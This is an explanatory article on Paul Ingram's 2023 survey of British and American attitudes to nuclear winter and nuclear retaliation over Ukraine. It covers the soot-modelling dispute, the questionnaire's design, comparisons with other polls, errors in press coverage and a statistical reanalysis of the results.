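# Paul Ingram's survey on nuclear winter and public support for nuclear retaliation

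## What did Ingram want to find out, and how did the survey work?

In January 2023 Paul Ingram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), surveyed 3,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States about nuclear war. He asked what they knew about nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failure that would follow if soot from burning cities rose into the stratosphere and blocked sunlight for years. He also asked whether they would support nuclear retaliation, meaning a nuclear strike on Russia if it used nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Half of the respondents in each country saw a short summary of the research on nuclear winter before they read about a fictional Russian attack. The other half read about the attack without seeing the summary. Ingram compared the two groups to find out whether knowing about nuclear winter makes people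 less willing to support retaliation.

Ingram had worked on nuclear weapons policy for much of his career. From 2007 to 2019 he directed the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank concerned with deterrence and disarmament. He also set up and ran the Trident Commission (2011–14), an inquiry into the future of Britain's nuclear weapons co-chaired by Des Browne, Malcolm Rifkind and Menzies Campbell, who came from three different parties. From 2019 he helped the Swedish Foreign Ministry draft the Stepping Stones Approach, a plan for disarmament by modest steps that became the basis of a sixteen-nation initiative. He then joined CSER. In CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2022) he recalled starting out as a teenage anti-nuclear campaigner and said the main focus of his career was promoting disarmament. His declared position on the policy his survey touched is a reason to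 examine the survey's wording closely, and his report includes the questionnaire.

The war in Ukraine prompted Ingram's survey. Russian leaders had warned that the conflict could lead to nuclear use, and Russian state media had made blunter threats. Ingram (2023) argued in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* that these threats had revived the fear of nuclear war in Europe, but that the public and perhaps its leaders remained ignorant of the worst consequence, nuclear winter. He thought the danger in Europe had last been this great in the early 1980s, when the films *Threads* and *The Day After* showed British and American audiences the aftermath of a nuclear war and anti-nuclear marches drew hundreds of thousands of people. He wanted to know how much public awareness remained from that period.

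### From burning cities to famine

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires with its flash of heat, which ignites materials kilometres away, and its blast wave, which wrecks buildings and causes more fires in the rubble. If there is enough to burn and the weather allows it, these fires can merge into a firestorm, a single blaze with a powerful rising column of hot air that carries soot upwards. The height the soot reaches matters more than any other step in the process. Soot in the lower atmosphere comes down within days or weeks, much of it in rain, but soot in the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years because sunlight heats the dark particles, which warm and lift the air around them. A committee requested by the US Congress examined each step, from the choice of targets to the effects on society, in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*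 (2025).

Once the soot has spread around the globe, it blocks sunlight, so temperatures and rainfall drop and growing seasons shorten for several years, as Robock, Xia and Mian explain in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (2026). Alan Robock and Lili Xia had also worked on the study that Ingram used for his infographics, which a team led from Rutgers University published in *Nature Food* in August 2022. The team combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food each country would have left. In the models, five million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere cut the calories from the world's main crops by 7% over the first five years, more than any drop since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, they fell by about 90% in the third and fourth years. The team assumed that exporting countries would stop selling food abroad, so people would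 starve even in places that were not attacked.

### The scenarios in the infographics

The Rutgers team modelled six amounts of soot, and Ingram's infographics presented three scenarios. His report gives these as shares of the American and Russian arsenals, and only three rows of the Rutgers table fit the shares he gives:

| Scenario | Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons and yield | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Total yield | Share of 1,560 megatons |
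|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, smaller war | 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 1.5 megatons | 0.1% |
| India–Pakistan, larger war | 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.08 billion | 25 megatons | 1.6% |
| War among the major powers | 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.34 billion | 440 megatons | 28% |

The famine figures count the people who would starve by the end of the second year if each country gave everyone else a survival ration of 1,911 kilocalories a day. They are based on 2010 populations, with no international food trade and half the grain now fed to livestock going to people instead. The University of Cambridge press release (2023) gave a death toll of 225 million for the smallest scenario, but the Rutgers table has 255 million, so the press office probably miscopied a digit.

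Ingram's percentages are arithmetically correct. He took the total explosive power of the American arsenal as just under 780 megatons and assumed the same for Russia, which gives 1,560 megatons. One hundred weapons of 15 kilotons total 1.5 megatons, or 0.096% of that. The other two rows come to 1.60% and 28.2%. The Russian figure is a guess, since published estimates of that arsenal omit many yields, as Ingram acknowledged in a footnote.

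Explosive power is also a poor guide to the danger, because the amount of soot depends on what burns. Each megaton produces more than three million tonnes of soot in the smallest scenario, but only about a third of a million in the largest. Counting warheads instead of megatons also gives a different impression. Robock and colleagues put the world's stock at roughly 12,000 weapons, so the smallest scenario's 100 weapons are nearly 1% of the total and the largest scenario's 4,400 are more than a third.

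### The dispute over the soot

Scientists have argued about nuclear winter since the first models of the early 1980s. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, those models dealt with a war between the superpowers, and later studies made the most extreme predictions of freezing less severe but still found a danger. In 2007, Robock and others studied a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each exploded fifty Hiroshima-sized weapons, and found that even this would cool the world for years.

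Researchers at Los Alamos, which designs American nuclear weapons, then modelled the same war. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, and then the climate. Their fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the five million that earlier studies had assumed. Nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they instead placed five million tonnes of soot directly in the upper troposphere, at about 9 to 13 kilometres, their model cooled the planet much as the earlier ones had. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether the soot would rise high enough.

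Robock and two colleagues replied that the Los Alamos fires were too weak. They said that the simulated city held too little fuel, that the wind was too strong, that the simulation was too short, and that it left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses in a smoke column, which pushes the smoke higher. The Los Alamos team answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019) that it had run further simulations with a range of fuel loads, that its wind of 2.4 metres per second was gentle enough for a firestorm, and that soot that rises high does so early. The team agreed that the effect of condensation needed more research. It also conceded that its simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities built largely of concrete.

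Wagman and colleagues (2020), at a second weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, simulated the same hundred explosions in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They found that the effect on climate depended on how much fuel burned. When the fires burned 10 kilograms of material per square metre, the soot soon washed out and the global climate did not change. When they burned 160 kilograms per square metre, and all hundred behaved like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with eight to fifteen in earlier work.

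Ross sees a political dispute that divides scientists by employer, with university and civilian scientists warning of severe cooling and scientists at the weapons laboratories, which have an interest in a usable arsenal, playing it down. The pattern is real, but the Livermore team's result fits neither camp, because the team found cooling under one set of assumptions and none under another. Robock and colleagues list the Livermore paper among those with results similar to their own, but that is true only for the heavier fuel load.

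The National Academies did not settle the matter. Their committee ran no models and gave no climate outcome for any of its four war scenarios, which ranged from a single detonation to 2,000 warheads. It judged the uncertainty relatively large for the fires and their emissions and for the response of human societies, and it recommended that modelling groups run the same cases and compare results. Robock and colleagues conclude from the report that severe effects could occur and that the only remaining question is how to model them better. Ross's reading is more cautious and closer to the report's own summary. In that reading, the committee accepted that large amounts of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet, but left open how much soot would rise and how badly people would suffer.

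Work published in 2026 has the same gap. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* (2026) describes a simulation in which the Northern Hemisphere cools by about 1°C in the first year, and Russia by about 5°C, with effects lasting about six years. But the simulated war puts five million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, according to the abstract of *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, and whether a small war would do that is disputed. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

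The smallest scenario in Ingram's infographics is therefore the least secure. It is the war that the Los Alamos study examined, and his figure of 0.1% depends on it. The study did not cover an exchange of thousands of weapons. Ingram told participants that the scale of the effect remained controversial. In his report he leaned towards the Rutgers side, citing Canadian wildfires of 2017 whose smoke rose to 23 kilometres and stayed up for more than eight months. The Los Alamos team had also cited forest fires, but to support the opposite conclusion. The Canadian smoke confirms that sunlight can lift soot, but those fires sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes of it, less than 0.5% of the amount in the smallest scenario.

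### The questionnaire

The survey ran on 25 January 2023 through Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. Prolific invited participants from a pool of about 84,000 recently active members in the two countries, and 1,500 from each country took part. Ingram mentions no quotas or weights to match them to the national populations, so the percentages may not reflect national opinion. He also does not state how he divided the participants into halves, and comparing the halves is only fair if people were assigned to them at random.

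The 750 people in each country's informed group first rated how much they had seen or heard about nuclear winter from the debates of the 1980s, recent media and recent academic studies. They then estimated how many people would die from blast and fire, from radiation and from starvation in a major war between the United States and Russia, on a scale that rose tenfold at each step from under a million to billions. Next, they had one minute to look at the two infographics, one on how nuclear winter works and one on the death tolls. The 750 people in the control group skipped all of this. The groups therefore differed in more than the infographics, because the informed group had also just estimated how many people a nuclear war would kill.

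Everyone then read two invented news items. In the first, dated 8 July 2023, forty Ukrainian missiles hit infrastructure and an oil refinery deep inside Russia, and President Putin promises terrible retaliation. Three fictional experts disagree about what the West should do if Russia uses nuclear weapons. One wants a proportional nuclear response, to make American threats of retaliation credible enough to deter attacks again. Another warns that a limited nuclear exchange would be very hard to contain, and wants NATO to drive Russian forces out of Ukraine. The third thinks the best chance for a settlement would come right after a strike. In the second item, a day later, Russia explodes three nuclear weapons of about 15 kilotons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 soldiers and civilians.

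Respondents rated five possible reactions by their government, each on a sliding scale from strong opposition to strong support:

1. a nuclear strike on Russia
2. conventional attacks on Russia's military installations in Ukraine and Crimea
3. a big increase in military supplies to Ukraine
4. an attempt at strict global sanctions, together with China, India and the European Union
5. an ultimatum to Russia to cease fire and negotiate or face a devastating response

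A note above the list warned that Russia was more likely to see the earlier options as a direct act of war, "risking a broader nuclear war". Because of this note and the experts' debate, the control group also read about the danger of escalation (the growth of a conflict from a few nuclear detonations to a large nuclear war). The survey therefore measures the added effect of a minute of information about nuclear winter on people who have just read about escalation. It cannot show how people respond when nobody has mentioned that danger.

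The options also have weaknesses. "Nuclear strike on Russia" could mean one warhead on a remote airfield or hundreds on cities, and respondents had to imagine which. The ultimatum is listed last, as the least provocative choice, even though it threatens devastation.

In a final question, participants rated how much several motives had affected their answers, from no impact to overwhelming impact. The motives included reducing Russia's ability to retaliate, punishing Russia as a signal to other aggressors, limiting other governments' support for Russia and avoiding all-out nuclear war. Another item combined the killing of civilians in other countries with global famine, so a high score on it could reflect either concern. The control group had seen no mention of famine before this item, which came after they had made their choices.

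The attack in the story could not by itself cause a nuclear winter. It involved three 15-kiloton weapons, while the smallest Rutgers scenario has a hundred, all on urban targets. Ingram describes the fictional detonations as falling on largely rural areas, and farmland holds far less fuel than a city. The news items don't mention the rural location. Even the Exeter simulation involved a hundred 15-kiloton weapons near the same border, according to the supplement to *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*. Ingram accepted that smaller exchanges would not cause a nuclear winter. He based his case on escalation, because he saw little evidence that leaders could keep a nuclear war limited once it had begun.

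The infographics are therefore relevant to the choice only if the respondent thinks a Western nuclear strike might lead to a much larger war. A respondent convinced that Russia would back down could believe every figure in them and still favour a strike. Another might already expect escalation to destroy London or Washington, and learn little from being told that famine would follow.

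## What did people know and support, and how was the survey reported?

Few respondents in the UK or the US thought they knew much about nuclear winter. In the UK, 3.2% claimed a good understanding from recent media or culture, 1.6% from recent academic studies and 5.4% from the debates of the 1980s. The US figures were higher, at 7.5%, 5.2% and 9.1%.

Only the informed group answered these questions, so each figure is a share of about 750 people. The British 3.2%, for instance, is 24 people. Some respondents claimed to know about nuclear winter from two or three of the sources, so adding the percentages would count them more than once. Depending on the overlap, 5% to 10% of the British group and 9% to 22% of the American group claimed a good understanding from at least one source.

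### What the self-ratings measure

Respondents moved a slider between "know a lot" and "never heard of it". Ingram published the share who placed themselves towards the "know a lot" end, but not where he set the cutoff or how the other responses were distributed. Someone who had read a couple of articles about nuclear winter and someone who had never heard of it could both fall outside his 3.2%. His figures don't show how many people had heard of nuclear winter, though several news outlets later took them to show this.

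Self-ratings also depend on confidence, so the Americans may have seen more about the subject than the British, or they may have been more willing to say they knew a lot.

Ingram asked the informed group to estimate the death toll, which was a better measure of knowledge because anyone familiar with the Rutgers study would have attributed far more deaths to starvation than to other causes. His report gives no results for that question. Factual questions can reveal gaps in knowledge directly. When the polling company YouGov (2026) asked Americans in July 2026 which countries have nuclear weapons, 77% correctly identified the United States and only 39% the United Kingdom.

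Ingram concluded that ideas of nuclear winter were mostly a lingering memory of the Cold War. The evidence for this is thin. The 1980s item drew about 16 more people than the recent-media item in the UK and about 12 more in the US. It also asked about beliefs "widely held in the 1980s", which people can learn about later, and respondents in their twenties were too young to remember the decade.

Robock and other climate scientists took nearly the opposite view that year. They wrote that awareness of nuclear winter was "now widespread" and credited it with restraining the nuclear powers, in a passage quoted in Nautilus' *When Sowing Fear Is a Public Service* (2023). Both views of the public could be right, since many people may have heard of nuclear winter even if few would say they know a lot about it.

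### Support for each response

Fewer than one in five respondents supported a nuclear strike on Russia: 292 of 1,500 in the UK (19.5%) and 290 of 1,500 in the US (19.3%). Most supported it only mildly. Strong supporters numbered 71 in the UK and 64 in the US, less than 5% of each sample. These totals combine the informed and control groups, so they include people who had just read about famine. In the control group alone, support was about 21% in both countries.

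Global sanctions were far more popular. In the UK, 84% supported them (58.9% strongly), and in the US, 77.9% did (52.1% strongly). Respondents rated each option separately, so they could support both sanctions and a nuclear strike. Some in the UK must have done so, because the percentages supporting each add up to more than 100%.

The report gives much less detail on the other three options. Ingram wrote that support for sending more military supplies and for conventional attacks on Russian forces in Ukraine was much higher than for nuclear retaliation, but he gave no percentages. The only results for the ultimatum are in a chart of strong support that has no numbers on its bars. A YouGov poll of Americans in March 2022, a month into the war, gives some idea of opinion on conventional force. It asked what NATO should do if Russia used nuclear weapons against Ukraine. Respondents favoured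 shooting down Russian military planes over Ukraine by 49% to 27%, and 38% supported sending NATO forces to Russia. Only 18% thought it a good idea for NATO to use nuclear weapons.

Men were more willing than women to support nuclear retaliation. Ingram reported support from 24.4% of men and 16.1% of women in the UK, and from 20.7% of men and 14.1% of women in the US. The British figures fit the national total if about 41% of the respondents were men, which is plausible. The American figures do not fit the US total of 19.3%, which would require about 79% of the respondents to be men.

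The American numbers would make sense if they described only the informed group. The University of Cambridge (2023) put support in that group at 17.6%, which matches the numbers if about 53% of the group were men. Ingram's report charts the gap between men and women separately for the informed and control groups, so he may have taken the American numbers from just one group by mistake. The gap is probably real, since other polls have found it too, but its size in the US is uncertain.

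### How other polls compare

Ingram recruited his respondents through Prolific, so YouGov's polls are an independent check on his results. In those polls, support for a nuclear response ranged from 7% to 62%, depending on who was attacked and how the question was asked.

YouGov described several nuclear attacks to Britons and asked them to choose one response from a list: nuclear retaliation, a declaration of war without nuclear weapons, action short of war, or nothing. It gave Americans a similar list in February 2024. In a separate survey that year, YouGov asked Britons whether they would support or oppose a nuclear counterattack if the UK itself came under nuclear attack, and it asked Americans the equivalent question.

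| Target of the nuclear attack | Form of the question | UK support for a nuclear response | US support for a nuclear response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine (Ingram's survey) | Rate each response separately | 19.5% | 19.3% |
| A Ukrainian military target | Choose one response | 7% | 11% |
| A Ukrainian city | Choose one response | 7% | 13% |
| The country's own forces | Choose one response | 17% | 27% |
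| One of the country's own cities | Choose one response | 27% | 38% |
| The country itself | Support or oppose | 55% | 62% |

Ingram's 19.5% and YouGov's 7% are not directly comparable, because YouGov asked respondents to choose a response from a list. Someone who would accept a nuclear strike but would rather fight a conventional war counts as a supporter in Ingram's survey but not in YouGov's. YouGov also recorded 26% of Britons as unsure how to respond to an attack on a Ukrainian military target, whereas Ingram's questionnaire has no "don't know" option. The same difference appears for an attack on a British city, where 27% of Britons chose nuclear retaliation from the list but 55% supported it when asked about it alone.

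The American poll of March 2022 is the closest match to Ingram's survey, because it asked about nuclear retaliation for Ukraine as a separate question. Its figure of 18% is close to his 19.3%. Only a third of its 1,000 respondents were asked the nuclear version, so the 18% has a margin of error of about four points either way. Even so, the agreement suggests that the result from Ingram's unweighted American sample was not wildly unusual. None of the British polls asked the question in that form.

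Americans are more willing to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on their own country than on an ally. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Hesitant to Use Nuclear Weapons to Defend Allies*, 62% supported American nuclear use if the United States suffered a nuclear attack, and 44% if a NATO ally did. Support for retaliating on behalf of Ukraine, which is not a NATO member, was less than half the figure for a NATO ally. The Council had reminded respondents that the United States has promised to defend its NATO allies with nuclear weapons, which may have raised the 44% figure.

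People oppose nuclear use much more strongly when asked about it in principle. In a YouGov poll for the Nuclear Education Trust, 68% of British adults called the use of nuclear weapons unacceptable in any circumstances, according to Peace News' *Not free from fear*. If that poll and the one that found 55% support for a counterattack describe the same public, at least 23% of Britons hold both views. The target matters too. A survey by the Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst found that 83% of Americans thought it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated civilian area. Ingram's survey did not specify a target for its "nuclear strike on Russia", so some supporters may have had only a military base in mind.

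The newest polls do not repeat Ingram's question. In autumn 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 56% of Americans thought their country should use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, 21% thought it should never use them, and 7% would allow their use in other circumstances as well. The 56% figure does not show support for retaliating on behalf of Ukraine, because the question did not specify who had been attacked.

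In June 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 8,029 British adults about the secret orders that each new prime minister writes for the country's nuclear submarines, to be opened if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Respondents chose among the four traditional options, and no answer drew more than 33%. At most 33% therefore chose retaliation, far below the 55% who supported a counterattack in 2024. The longer list of options is one likely reason for the difference.

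Opinion may also have changed since Ingram's survey. YouGov (2026) found that 53% of Britons expected another world war within five to ten years, up 12 points from April 2025. This expectation could make people more supportive of deterrent threats or more afraid of carrying them out, but YouGov did not ask which.

### From the press release to the news

Several of the mistakes in the coverage came from the University of Cambridge's press office. It wrote that the survey had asked all 3,000 participants about their knowledge of nuclear winter, when only half had answered those questions. It also treated answers given on a slider as yes or no, reporting that 3.2% of Britons had heard about nuclear winter from contemporary media or culture. Both errors appear again in CSER's *Public awareness of ‘nuclear winter’ is too low given current risks* (2023).

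The second error matters more, because it presents a shortage of people confident in their expertise as near-total ignorance. *No Sunny Days For A Decade, Extreme Cold And Starvation* (Carter and Danise, 2023), published in Forbes, reported that just 3.2% of people in the UK and 7.5% in the US had heard of nuclear winter in contemporary media or culture. It did report the retaliation figures as Ingram gave them, and it mentioned the control group. *Risk of nuclear winter underestimated by most people* (Ionescu, 2023) described the same small percentages as the people "familiar with" nuclear winter and left out the infographic experiment.

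ScienceAlert (2023) first reported correctly that only a small share of people claimed to be well informed, but a few paragraphs later it gave the same figures as the share who had heard about the consequences of nuclear war. El Mundo distinguished between the two in its Spanish headline, reporting that many people have heard of nuclear winter but very few know what it is. Ingram's results fit the claim that very few know what it is. It is plausible that many have heard of it, but he published no figure for that.

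Another mistake was in how the university and CSER described the fictional news reports that respondents read. They said the reports described nuclear attacks by Russia on Ukraine "and vice versa", but nothing in the questionnaire suggests that Ukraine's missiles carry nuclear warheads. Whoever wrote the phrase probably meant that each country attacks the other. Phys.org copied it in *Public awareness of 'nuclear winter' too low given current risks, argues expert* (2023), a nearly word-for-word reprint of the release. In *We Are Not Frightened Enough*, written for IFLScience, Moul (2023) rephrased it as Russia using nuclear weapons against Ukraine "or the other way around". Forbes and ScienceAlert correctly mentioned only the Russian nuclear attack.

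The release also attributed the Rutgers climate study to Nature instead of Nature Food. Phys.org corrected this in the text but listed Nature Food as the journal for the whole item, which could lead readers to think that Ingram's survey had appeared there, though CSER published it. ScienceAlert told its readers that Ingram was the sole author and that the report had not been peer reviewed, but it wrongly said that the infographics came from the 2022 study. Coll Ingram designed them for CSER using the study's numbers.

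Some outlets added claims of their own. The Daily Mail's headline attributed the call for urgent public education to "scientists", though only Ingram made it in the release. Moul fairly described the self-ratings as what people thought they knew, but also wrote that public appreciation of the dangers was at its lowest since the Cold War. Ingram surveyed people once and had no earlier results for comparison, so he could not have found a decline.

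ScienceAlert wrote that support for retaliation "dropped" by 13% in the UK and 16% in the US among people who had seen the infographics. But each person gave an opinion on retaliation only once, so Ingram did not observe anyone changing their mind.

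## Did learning about nuclear winter reduce support for retaliation?

In both countries, support for a nuclear strike on Russia was lower in the informed group than in the control group. British support was 20.8% in the control group and 18.1% in the informed group, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. American support was 21% and 17.6%, a difference of 3.4 points. Ingram reported these differences as relative falls of 13% and 16%, which sound larger.

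Ingram printed the counts behind these percentages in both his summary and his key findings, but he swapped the countries in the key findings. The summary lists 157 British supporters in the control group and 135 in the informed group, and 158 and 131 American supporters. The summary must be right, because its British counts add up to the 292 British supporters he reported in total. Its American counts add up to 289, one short of his American total. The groups were probably not exactly 750 each, since groups of about 755 and 745 would reproduce the published percentages.

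### Could chance explain the difference?

Two random samples of the same public will rarely give exactly the same percentage, so the groups would probably have differed somewhat even if the infographics had no effect. In a box beside his key findings, Ingram wrote that all the statistics in that section were "statistically significant at a 95% confidence level", but he did not name a test. The section also includes figures he did not compare with anything, such as the 84% British support for sanctions, and it is unclear what significance would mean for them. He may have been referring to margins of error.

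The usual check is a two-proportion test, which assumes that the infographics made no difference. In the UK, both groups would then have the same underlying level of support, about 19.5%, and two groups of 750 would typically differ by about two points by chance. The actual gap, 2.9 points if the groups were exactly 750, is 1.4 times that typical difference. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. The figures below are calculations from Ingram's counts and do not appear in his report.

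| Country | Supporters in control group | Supporters in informed group | Fall in points (95% interval) | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 157 of 750 | 135 of 750 | 2.9 (−1.1 to 6.9) | 0.15 |
| US | 158 of 750 | 131 of 750 | 3.6 (−0.4 to 7.6) | 0.08 |
| Both | 315 of 1,500 | 266 of 1,500 | 3.3 (0.4 to 6.1) | 0.02 |

Neither country's result is statistically significant by itself, contrary to what Ingram wrote, but the combined result is. With groups of 755 and 745, the p-values rise to about 0.19 for Britain, 0.10 for the United States and 0.04 for the two combined, which doesn't change these conclusions. A more lenient, one-sided test, which counts only falls in support, would bring the American p-value just under 0.05 if the groups were equal, but not the British one.

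Combining the countries is sensible because the British and American respondents answered the same questionnaire on the same day, and support fell by similar amounts in both. It is also slightly suspect, because the choice came after seeing that neither result was conclusive on its own. The informed group was probably less willing to support a strike, by somewhere between almost nothing and six percentage points.

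The survey was too small to reliably detect a small drop in support. If learning about nuclear winter really reduced support for retaliation from 21% to 18%, a survey with 750 people in each group would detect the drop only about three times in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take about 2,700 people in each group.

A different analysis of the same answers might have been more sensitive. Ingram sorted the slider positions into five categories, but his headline comparison counts only the people on the supporting side. Someone who moved from neutral to strong opposition after seeing the infographics would not affect it. Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks, suggested scoring the categories from −2 to 2 and dividing the difference between the two groups' average scores by the spread of the answers. This would use everyone's response and give a single measure of the effect.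 The result could be stronger or weaker than the test above, but it can't be calculated from Ingram's chart of the five categories because the chart has no numbers.

### Democrats and Conservatives

Among voters for the parties then in government, support for retaliation was about a third lower in the informed group than in the control group. It was 15.8% compared with 24.6% among American Democrats, and 22.3% compared with 33.3% among British Conservatives. Ingram reported this drop of "a full one third" in the first paragraph of his summary, and the University of Cambridge featured it in its press release.

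His counts and percentages show how many voters were in each group, and subtracting these figures from the national totals gives the results for everyone else. This again assumes that each group had 750 people.

| Respondents | Support in control group | Support in informed group | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Democrats | 96 of 390 (24.6%) | 66 of 418 (15.8%) | 0.002 |
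| Other US respondents | 62 of 360 (17.2%) | 65 of 332 (19.6%) | 0.42 |
| UK Conservatives | 38 of 114 (33.3%) | 27 of 121 (22.3%) | 0.06 |
| Other UK respondents | 119 of 636 (18.7%) | 108 of 629 (17.2%) | 0.48 |

The fall in support among Americans came entirely from Democrats. Among other Americans, support was slightly higher in the informed group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The survey included so few Conservatives that a difference of 11 points is still not statistically significant at the conventional threshold.

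The Democratic result comfortably passes the significance threshold, but that threshold assumes a single comparison chosen in advance. A researcher who divides a sample by party, sex and age can make many comparisons. With ten independent comparisons and no real effect anywhere, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant. Grilo raised this worry about the survey, because its many categories make it possible to test a lot of hypotheses and publish only the significant results. Ingram did not explain why he singled out the governing parties, and he gave no separate results for Republicans or Labour voters. One plausible reason is that leaders may pay particular attention to their own voters, but he did not say he had planned the comparison beforehand.

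The Democratic result remains statistically significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons, so it would be wrong to dismiss it. But it is odd that Democrats were more willing than other Americans to support a nuclear strike in the control group and less willing in the informed group. Support for Ukraine might explain the first difference, and greater trust in climate science the second. Alternatively, the control group may by chance have included unusually many hawkish Democrats, which would make the infographics look more effective than they were. Only a repeat of the survey could decide between these explanations.

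### What changed people's answers?

Even if the difference between the groups is real, knowledge of nuclear winter may not have caused it. The infographic of death tolls showed both the 360 million people the explosions would kill directly and the number who would starve. Either figure could have lowered support for retaliation.

The informed group's extra questions about death tolls may also have had an effect. Someone who has just chosen between answers in the tens and hundreds of millions is already thinking about a large nuclear war when the questions about Ukraine begin.

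Respondents may also have guessed the survey's purpose. People who answer three questions about their knowledge of nuclear winter, study two graphics on mass starvation and then rate a nuclear strike can probably tell which answer the researcher expects, and some may give it for that reason. They also gave their ratings within minutes of seeing the graphics, and Ingram did not contact them again to find out whether the effect lasted.

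Ingram asked all participants about their motives, which might have shown whether the infographics worked through fear of famine. If they did, the informed group should have given more weight to the item about killing foreign civilians or triggering global famine. But Ingram published no results for that question. Grilo suspected that the two groups' answers did not differ significantly, because Ingram would presumably have mentioned a significant difference in a report about nuclear winter. The suspicion is reasonable, but the omission is weak evidence for it, because Ingram also left out results that had no bearing on his argument, such as the percentages supporting conventional attacks.

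When another reader expressed surprise at how little the infographics had achieved, Grilo replied that they took only a minute to look at, so even a small effect could be worthwhile. On the combined figures, one fewer person supported a strike for about every thirty who saw the infographics. That would be a good result for a minute's viewing if the change lasted and the infographics caused it.

### Stronger effects in other experiments

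Information about nuclear weapons has had much larger effects elsewhere. Koch and Wells (2019) ran an experiment with YouGov in 2018, which they reported in *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?* Respondents had to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a country that was trying to build nuclear weapons. Some received no information about the aftermath, some read about damage to buildings and the surrounding environment, and some read about the injuries civilians would suffer. Of those who received no information, 22% chose the nuclear strike, compared with 14% of those who read about the injuries. The difference was far wider when Koch and Wells asked whether respondents would approve if the president ordered a nuclear strike anyway. Of those who received no information, 67% said they would, compared with 35% of those who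 read about the injuries.

The eight-point fall on the first question is more than double Ingram's, possibly for several reasons. Koch and Wells described burns and other injuries that the strike itself would cause, whereas famine would follow only if the war grew. They also offered a conventional attack on the same target as a substitute. The journal article on their research covers a second experiment, in which an explicit risk of nuclear retaliation also reduced support, according to Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022). Ingram warned both of his groups about a broader nuclear war, so that warning had probably already turned some people against a strike, whether or not they saw the infographics.

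Large death tolls alone do surprisingly little to reduce support for nuclear strikes. In July 2015, Scott Sagan of Stanford and Benjamin Valentino of Dartmouth asked a representative sample of Americans about an imaginary war in which Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war, and the president can either send troops to Tehran or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city. Sagan was most shocked that 60% would approve of killing two million Iranian civilians to prevent an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers, according to Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Approving of a strike didn't always mean preferring it, though. War on the Rocks pointed out that when respondents compared the options, they preferred the ground offensive to the strike that would kill two million, but not to one that would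 kill 100,000.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reported later experiments that varied the number of civilian deaths and American soldiers at risk in the Iran story. Researchers recruited 2,957 Americans through Prolific in autumn 2024 and randomly assigned them to different versions. Overall, 31.6% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to continuing the ground war. Support was only four points lower, at 27.6%, when the strike would kill two million. The risk to American soldiers had a much larger effect. Support for the smaller strike rose from 13.8% when the story mentioned no soldiers at risk to 50% when it mentioned 40,000.

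The researchers attribute the weak response to Iranian deaths partly to psychic numbing, the tendency of feelings not to grow in proportion to the number of victims. This would also help explain why a graphic showing billions of deaths moved so few of Ingram's respondents. The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear winter would starve people in the respondents' own countries as well as foreigners, whereas the Iranian deaths endangered nobody at home.

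People respond more to death tolls when they can compare them. After making their first choice, participants in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* considered both strikes and the ground war together. Among those who had first seen only the strike that would kill two million, total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6% to 40%, nearly all of it for the smaller strike, which would kill 100,000. Some described that toll as a bargain. Information about the worst nuclear outcome can therefore make a lesser one look acceptable. Ingram's infographics carried a similar risk, since one warhead on a Russian base might seem moderate beside a war that starves billions. His results give no sign that this happened on balance, but it could have offset part of the infographics' effect.

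Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, found a much stronger response to casualties. In January 2023, the same month as Ingram's survey, they described military strikes to 1,046 Americans and randomly varied the weapon, its chance of success and the number of civilians it would kill. Expected civilian casualties affected support the most, but respondents still disliked nuclear weapons most when casualties and effectiveness were the same. Casualties may be easier to weigh when respondents see several features of a strike than when they see a single large number.

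Whether men or women are more willing to use nuclear weapons seems to depend on whose lives are at stake in the question. In the Iran experiments, women were more likely than men to favour a nuclear strike in all ten versions that gave the number of American soldiers whose deaths it would prevent. When the story mentioned no such deaths, men were more likely to favour it. Ingram's scenario put no British or American soldiers in immediate danger, and men were more willing than women to retaliate.

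### Would the effect survive an argument?

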